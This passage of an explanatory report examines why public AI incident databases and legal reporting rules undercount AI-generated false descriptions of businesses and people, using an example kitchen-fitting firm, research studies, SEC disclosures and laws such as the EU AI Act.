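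The OECD monitor also lists 5,312 hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service groups more than 150,000 news articles a day into events. Language models then screen about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep around ten. If an article appears more than four days after an event, the software will probably treat it as a new event, so a long-running story can produce several entries.

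The databases also overlap. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined all three, removed OECD entries that involved no actual harm and merged duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The databases differ in what they count as an incident, and in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) write that there was no general agreement on this as of July 2025.

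### Six filters between a false answer and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass to enter a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The case of the kitchen-fitting firm, falsely described in AI answers as taking deposits and disappearing, could fail to pass any of them.

Before anyone can report an incident, someone has to detect the harm, but the firm's owner can't distinguish an average loss of 1.35 sales a month from ordinary bad luck. Someone must then attribute the loss to an AI system. If a customer mentions having read something bad online, the owner will probably look at review sites first. A record of the answer also has to survive, but the answer disappears when the customer closes the window, and the next search may not reproduce it.

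Even if the owner obtains a screenshot, the owner or someone else has to show it to a person who will report it. The owner may send it only to Google, or to nobody, because a newspaper article would repeat the accusation to people who had never heard it. If a local paper does publish the story, the story still has to be added to a database and fall within its scope. Most AIID contributors submit cases they have read about in an article, and 123 named contributors account for 84% of all submissions.

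Few small firms will have all the advantages that got Wolf River Electric past most of these obstacles: its customers blamed Google, one of them sent a screenshot, and the company could afford a lawsuit, which the New York Times covered.

A case must pass six filters to reach a database. The share that gets there is the product of the shares that pass each filter, each measured among the cases that passed the previous one. If every filter lets half the cases through, 1.6% (0.5⁶) reach a database, or about 156 of 10,000 misdescriptions. If every filter lets a third through, only 0.14% do, or about 14 of 10,000.

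Nobody has measured these shares for misdescription, and they surely differ between victims. A fake video of a film star might have a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, which gives it a 53% chance of being recorded. That is nearly 400 times the chance for a case with a one-in-three chance of passing each filter.

Incident databases miss these harms mainly because the people and organisations affected don't know they have been misdescribed, which limits how much other improvements to reporting can achieve. An easier submission form would be useful, but only to those who know they have something to report.

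### Which failures become news

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 AIID incidents and their 4,743 reports. They warn that the media favour surprising or controversial stories, that only a very small fraction of the reported incidents reach the database, and that the submitted reports are almost all in English. Certain kinds of incident recur, such as Tesla crashes, scams with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and police use of gunshot detectors. This pattern partly reflects who submits reports, as a small team of editors sent in many of the police cases.

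An AI answer that wrongly describes a restaurant as permanently closed is neither surprising nor controversial, though it could harm the restaurant more than a strange chatbot remark harms anyone. Errors also become less newsworthy as they become familiar. Newspapers in several countries covered the case in which ChatGPT wrongly said a Norwegian father had murdered his children, but they may not cover the fiftieth such case. The number of recorded misdescriptions could therefore fall even as misdescriptions become more common.

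The number of reports per incident is also a poor measure of importance. Richards and colleagues heard from one contributor who would stop looking for more articles about an incident when new ones added nothing, or when time ran out.

### Why a quietly repeated claim is hard to file

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) points out that harms that build up without a single triggering event are unlikely to appear in incident databases. The false claim about the kitchen firm appears 180 times a month, or 2,160 times a year, but no single appearance is much of an event. The claim also falls outside AIAAIC's definition, which requires something sudden that becomes public.

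In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), AIID editors McGregor, Paeth and Lam call the database's definition of an incident "eventy" and describe a backlog of submissions that did not meet it. They now file many of these as "issues", a category for harms that have not yet occurred or that nobody has detected.

The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) accepts a "traceable episode" as well as a single event, and dates the episode from the first known harm. It counts damage to reputation as harm, even if the damage is short-lived. A year of false answers about the kitchen firm could therefore qualify as one incident.

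However, the same guide says that a false chatbot answer is not automatically an incident, and that editors should look for someone who relied on it or for some other concrete consequence. An incorrect answer that nobody relied on is usually an issue or a product error. The kitchen firm would need a customer who says they believed the claim, but those customers have gone to other firms. A strict reading of the rule might also exclude the false embezzlement claim about Mark Walters, because its only known reader didn't believe it.

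This rule is sensible for a catalogue of harms but poorly suited to audits. Suppose an audit of a professional register finds false criminal accusations against 40 people. Under the guide, errors that stay inside a test are presumed not to be incidents, and studies of a general pattern are filed as issues. Each of the 40 cases might not count as an incident until someone found a patient or an employer who had acted on the accusation.

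The OECD's definition includes a series of events, so it covers repetition, but it limits harm to four types. These are harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It doesn't list harm to reputation. A false accusation against a person can count as a violation of rights, and the OECD's monitor has an entry for Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google. A firm's lost sales are harder to fit into any of the four types.

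Even when a database records a case, the entry shows little about the scale of the harm. The database would count the kitchen firm's case as one incident whether its customers saw the claim ten times or 2,160 times.

### What 499 generative-AI incidents have in common

Li and colleagues did the most detailed study of who appears in these databases. They combined the AIID and AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) was at fault. They left out the OECD monitor because software selects its cases and its definition is broader. Two researchers labelled each incident with up to two harms, up to two harmed parties and every cause that applied. If it was unclear from a report whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst plausible outcome.

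Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system, but the causes of those incidents make this weaker evidence about misdescribed parties than it seems.

| Cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 |
| Problematic data collection and use | 86 |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI | 80 |
| Hallucination | 56 |
| Failure to meet users' expectations, such as gibberish | 36 |

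Malicious use contributed to 40% of the incidents and hallucination to 11%, though an incident can have several causes. The typical outsider in these databases is the victim of a deepfake that somebody made on purpose, such as an executive whose cloned voice orders a bank transfer, a politician in a fake video, or a teenager in a fake nude image. Unlike a misdescribed builder, these victims have a culprit to blame and usually a file to show the police or a journalist.

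The study defines hallucination as false, misleading or inaccurate claims that a system presents as facts, which covers most misdescriptions. But many of the 56 hallucination cases don't involve a misdescribed outsider. Hallucination was the most frequent cause of harm to people who used the system, and one group of cases consists of invented material that somebody submitted to a court. The number of misdescribed outsiders among the 499 incidents is therefore probably well below 56, though Li and colleagues don't give a separate figure. Text systems were involved in 219 incidents, more than any other kind, so a shortage of text-based AI can't explain the low number.

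### Whose reputation the study counted

Reputational harm was the only category that tended to fall on parties who had interacted with the AI system. This result seems to contradict the earlier sections, and a hasty reader could conclude from it that AI rarely damages the reputation of outsiders.

The study's definitions suggest a different explanation. Its "interacting" parties include individual users, organisations that use AI, and the companies that develop or deploy it. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay started posting racist messages in 2016, the damage to Microsoft's reputation would be a harm to an interacting party. So would the damage to a magazine's reputation when readers catch it publishing AI-written articles. Stories about companies embarrassed by their own AI are popular with journalists.

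Damage to an outsider's reputation can also be recorded under another heading. Some of the deepfakes made people appear to say offensive things, and Li and colleagues describe these people as defamed but discuss the cases under harms to autonomy, the category that includes impersonation. The researchers also kept only the two most severe harms per incident, which could hide more cases. If a false accusation led to threats and a lost job, the damage to the person's reputation might not have been recorded.

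### A study with the opposite result

In *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024), Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify 639 incidents by what happened, where the harm originated and who suffered it. Li and colleagues report that the vast majority of those incidents harmed the person using the system, and that most were not malicious. In Li and colleagues' own study, most incidents harmed outsiders, and malicious use was the most common single cause.

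They attribute the difference to the technologies covered, because Velázquez and colleagues included all kinds of AI. This is plausible, since the driver in a Tesla crash is a user, while the victim of a deepfake has usually never used the program that made it. A separate study of speech generators also found that most harms fell on people who weren't using them. But one team labelled its incidents by hand and the other used software, so some of the difference may come from the labelling.

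Neither result reveals much about misdescription, because both depend on which cases people report. Suppose the databases contain one in ten malicious incidents but only one in 10,000 misdescriptions. The 198 recorded malicious incidents would then represent 1,980 actual ones, while 20 recorded misdescriptions would represent 200,000. If the databases instead contained one in five misdescriptions, those 20 would represent only 100. The databases would hold the same records in both cases, so the recorded shares can't show which problem is more common.

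### What companies disclose themselves

AI companies receive complaints and hold logs, so they could report cases that never make the news. Allmendinger and colleagues checked how often they do. US securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and matched them to AI incidents by type of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the incident.

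In half of these incidents, the company never disclosed the relevant type of risk. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

False or misleading information was among the better-disclosed risks, in a group of types for which companies failed to disclose between 30% and 42% of incidents. But the test for disclosure is generous, because it counts a general warning that a company's AI may produce inaccurate output, which can't help a plumber find out that the AI has called him a fraud. Many warnings also name only the company itself as the party that might suffer. In the related category of AI failures and limitations, this was true for 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents.

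The law explains much of this. A loss of $10,800 a month could ruin a kitchen fitter, but it wouldn't affect anyone's decision to buy shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. A misdescription matters to investors only if it leads to a large judgment or if thousands of people sue. The study also leaves out companies that weren't registered with the regulator, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

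### Legal duties to report

The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents from companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" AI systems and from developers of the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software that employers use to screen job applicants. A search summary about a builder generally isn't high-risk, so a report about it would have to come from the developer of the underlying model.

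The act doesn't make clear whether a misdescription counts as a serious incident. Its definition covers death and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A false murder accusation could arguably be such a breach, because data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate. A misdescribed company has a weaker case, because data protection law mostly doesn't cover companies and its lost sales would have to count as serious harm to property. Mengesha and colleagues criticise the definition for leaving out many harms that most people would call serious.

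Even if a case is reported, the public might not learn about it. Reports go to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and nobody has to combine or publish them.

California's SB 53 is narrower. It applies to a handful of developers of the most advanced models and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system. A false claim about a doctor doesn't qualify, even if many patients read it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has a similar scope. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues had found no other jurisdiction that requires or encourages reports specifically about AI incidents.

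A law could require AI companies to report any false accusation of crime or professional misconduct that they have confirmed and that appears in more than a set number of stored answers. These reports would bypass the newspapers and volunteers on whom the databases now depend. They would still miss most cases unless companies also had to look for errors, because otherwise companies would confirm only the errors that someone complained about.

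### What the databases are good for

The number of recorded cases is a minimum for the number that occurred, and Mengesha and colleagues use it that way in their estimates. This minimum can be extremely low. In their example about chatbots and self-harm, the AIID contained two full matches for 2024, while they estimated 2.4 million conversations.

An analyst should also check the entries before calling the count a minimum. The AIID records allegations without establishing whether they are true, so an entry about a lawsuit doesn't prove that the AI's statement was false. Counting the same case in two databases, or twice in the OECD monitor, would also inflate the count.

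The databases are more useful for learning how errors happen. A developer who finds a case like Martin Bernklau's there can test whether a new model also confuses court reporters with the criminals they write about, and can't easily claim afterwards that the error was unforeseeable.

Incident databases also preserve evidence that might otherwise vanish. In their guide, Atherton and McGregor instruct contributors to save the full text of each source without rewriting it, and to prefer public documents that establish the event directly. In a misdescription case, such a document could be a court filing that quotes the false answer and lists the pages the answer cited. They also favour leaving out the names of harmed people when readers don't need them, which lowers the risk that the database will spread the accusation.

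The entries are less informative about what happened after an incident. Richards and colleagues found reports tagged as company responses for only 48 of the 962 incidents, and 97% of those reports did not meet the AIID's own definition of a response. Many covered the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers. The entries therefore rarely show whether a company corrected a false claim or whether the claim came back.

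The OECD plans to accept direct submissions and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Court rulings would bring in cases like those from Munich and Aachen even if no large newspaper covered them. Direct submissions would let an owner who has a screenshot report the harm without talking to a journalist. The kitchen firm's owner, who has noticed only a few slow months, would have nothing to send.
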